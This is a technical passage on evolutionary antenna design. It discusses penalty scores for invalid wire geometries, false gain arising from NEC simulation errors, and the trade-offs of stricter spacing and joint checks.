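Rejecting every invalid design doesn't show the algorithm how to fix one, so Linden recommended larger penalties for larger violations. He imagined ten resistors in series, each between 1 and 100 ohms, whose total may not exceed 500 ohms. The program adds up the resistances first and penalises any excess without running a simulation. If it chose the values evenly at random, the average total would be 505 ohms, so about half of the first generation would break the limit, but with graded penalties the algorithm could still learn from those designs.

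He also warned that an invalid design should not look like a valid but poor one. For an antenna score where lower is better, one formula that follows both pieces of advice is

F = F_bad + c Σ (1 − d/d_min)

The sum covers every pair of wires closer than the minimum distance d_min, F_bad is worse than any valid score, and c is a positive constant. In three dimensions, the penalty falls as two crossing wires move apart. In a flat antenna, the distance between crossing wires is zero no matter how far one extends past the other, so the formula mainly counts crossings.

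Koza and colleagues gave a "debilitating" score to any antenna that NEC-4 could not simulate. This penalty works for designs that make the program fail. Crossing wires usually do not make it fail, but the team's straight-line encoding had already ruled them out.

Other scores measure symptoms of a bad design rather than its geometry. Chuprin and colleagues included the shape of the radiation pattern in their score, partly to avoid well-matched antennas with "unphysical superdirective gains". They also penalised the number of wires, which cut the typical number from about 120 to 60. Many of the removed wires had carried little current, and using fewer wires also reduces the number of closed loops, which NEC-2 can model badly.

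Casula and Mazzarella relied on input match and heat loss. They argued that a score based only on distant radiation leaves the problem too open, because many different antennas produce the same pattern. Requiring a low VSWR across a band narrows the choice and, in their view, prevents superdirective designs, those that rely on supergain. Their own results show that a good match isn't enough. They evolved one antenna for perfectly conducting metal and another for copper, with the same requirements:

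| | Designed for perfect metal | Designed for copper |
|---|---|---|
| Size (wavelengths) | 0.33 × 0.22 × 0.40 | 0.47 × 0.30 × 1.30 |
| Reported maximum directivity (dBi) | 26 | 20 |
| Harrington's benchmark (dBi) | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Bandwidth for VSWR below 2 | 14% | 18% |
| Efficiency in copper | "very low" | 90% |

The benchmark values were calculated for this report from the antennas' sizes, using the smallest sphere that encloses each one. When Casula and Mazzarella simulated the first antenna in copper, its VSWR stayed similar but most of the power turned into heat. They concluded that the antenna was nearly superdirective and unusable. Including copper's resistance during the search produced the larger, more efficient antenna.

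False gain is another possible explanation for the first antenna. A superdirective antenna 18 dB above the benchmark would store enormous energy and have a bandwidth far below 14 per cent. If NEC-2 had greatly underestimated the input power, the directivity would also be too high, because the program derives radiated power from input power. Ordinary copper losses would also look large compared with the underestimated input. An average gain test could distinguish these explanations, but Casula and Mazzarella do not report one.

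The copper antenna is less extreme, but its gain is still more than 5 dB above the benchmark. Their later 20-element array is also less extreme, but its reported gain of more than 18 dB still exceeds its benchmark of about 16.4 dB. The array is only 1.72 wavelengths long, and a standard Yagi of the same length reached 12 to 13 dB in their simulations. Exceeding the benchmark does not prove that a gain is false, but they report no measurements of any of these antennas, so their check for close and intersecting elements can't be taken as proof that the gains are real.

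Including heat loss limits false gain, but only loosely. The calculated input power includes the heat loss, so it cannot be less than that loss unless the rest of the calculated power is negative. If a real antenna's heat loss is 1 per cent of its radiated power, NEC could still overstate its gain by up to about 20 dB.

The ST5 team's score allowed for manufacturing errors. The program simulated each branching antenna several times, with small random changes to the joint angles and wire radii, and kept the worst score. Lohn and colleagues observed that antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies. For promising designs, Casula and Mazzarella averaged the score over the original and two randomly altered copies.

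Random changes can expose a design whose score depends on an exact position, such as a match point just inside another wire. They work less well against ordinary crossings, because two wires that cross near their middles will probably still cross after a small change. Averaging the scores is also weaker than keeping the worst one, because one very high false gain can offset two poor results.

### What the checks cost

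Stricter checks reject many more designs. The estimates below are for random seven-wire antennas of the kind Linden evolved, with wires of 1 millimetre radius and 12-millimetre segments:

| Reason for rejection | Minimum version | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Unjoined wires too close | about a quarter | about half |
| A joint too sharp | about 4% | about half |
| Either | about 30% | about three-quarters |

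Rejecting designs takes little computing time. The stricter check would need about 2,000 random designs to fill a first generation of 500 antennas, but most of them never reach NEC. Children are a bigger problem, because two valid parents can produce an invalid child. If a program discards every invalid child, a wire can reach a better position on the far side of another wire only by jumping there in a single crossover or mutation. A graded penalty allows intermediate steps.

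A strict test can also reject good antennas. Linden's seven-wire antenna passes the minimum joint test but fails the stricter one at four of its six joints. The six-wire antenna, whose sharpest joint is about 27 degrees, would also fail the stricter test if it had the same wire radius and segment length. Yet both antennas radiated roughly as NEC-2 predicted. The minimum test was probably adequate for them because they were scored only on relative gain, which is less sensitive to errors in input power. A stricter test is easier to justify when the score uses absolute gain.

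Tight encodings may exclude good designs too. *A Comparison of Genetic Programming with Genetic Algorithms for Wire Antenna Design* (Williams and Molteno, 2008) compared fixed-length strings with genetic programming, which evolves building instructions of varying length. Genetic programming gave better results for the same computing effort, and a more expressive set of instructions improved its results greatly. But a freer encoding creates more opportunities for false gain, so better calculated scores alone do not show how much real performance a tight encoding loses.

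Even a well-chosen minimum spacing may not remove the error. If false gain increases as two wires approach each other, the highest-scoring valid design is likely to have them right at the minimum. In Cebik's simulations of two parallel rods, the false gain was 1.1 dB at a spacing of two diameters and about 0.3 dB at four. The stricter test in the table allows two diameters, so it is too lenient for long parallel rods when the score rewards absolute gain. Lohn, Kraus and colleagues used a minimum of five diameters for their Yagis.

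That limit would be hard to apply to crooked-wire antennas, because it would reject at least 80 per cent of random seven-wire designs for spacing alone. A program could instead apply the larger distance only to wires that run nearly parallel for some length, where the error can build up more. It could also run the average gain test on designs close to the threshold before selecting them as parents.

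Linden, Casula and Mazzarella, Chuprin and colleagues, and the ST5 team do not report the same search with and without their geometry constraints. The comparison between perfect metal and copper comes closest, but it tested the effect of heat loss. A direct test would run Linden's tree search with and without the crossing check, using the same random first generations and a score that rewards absolute gain. The average gain test would then show how much of the winners' gain was false. Each run would have taken less than a day on a 1997 computer, assuming about 3,500 simulations, as in Linden's later tree experiments, at less than 20 seconds each.
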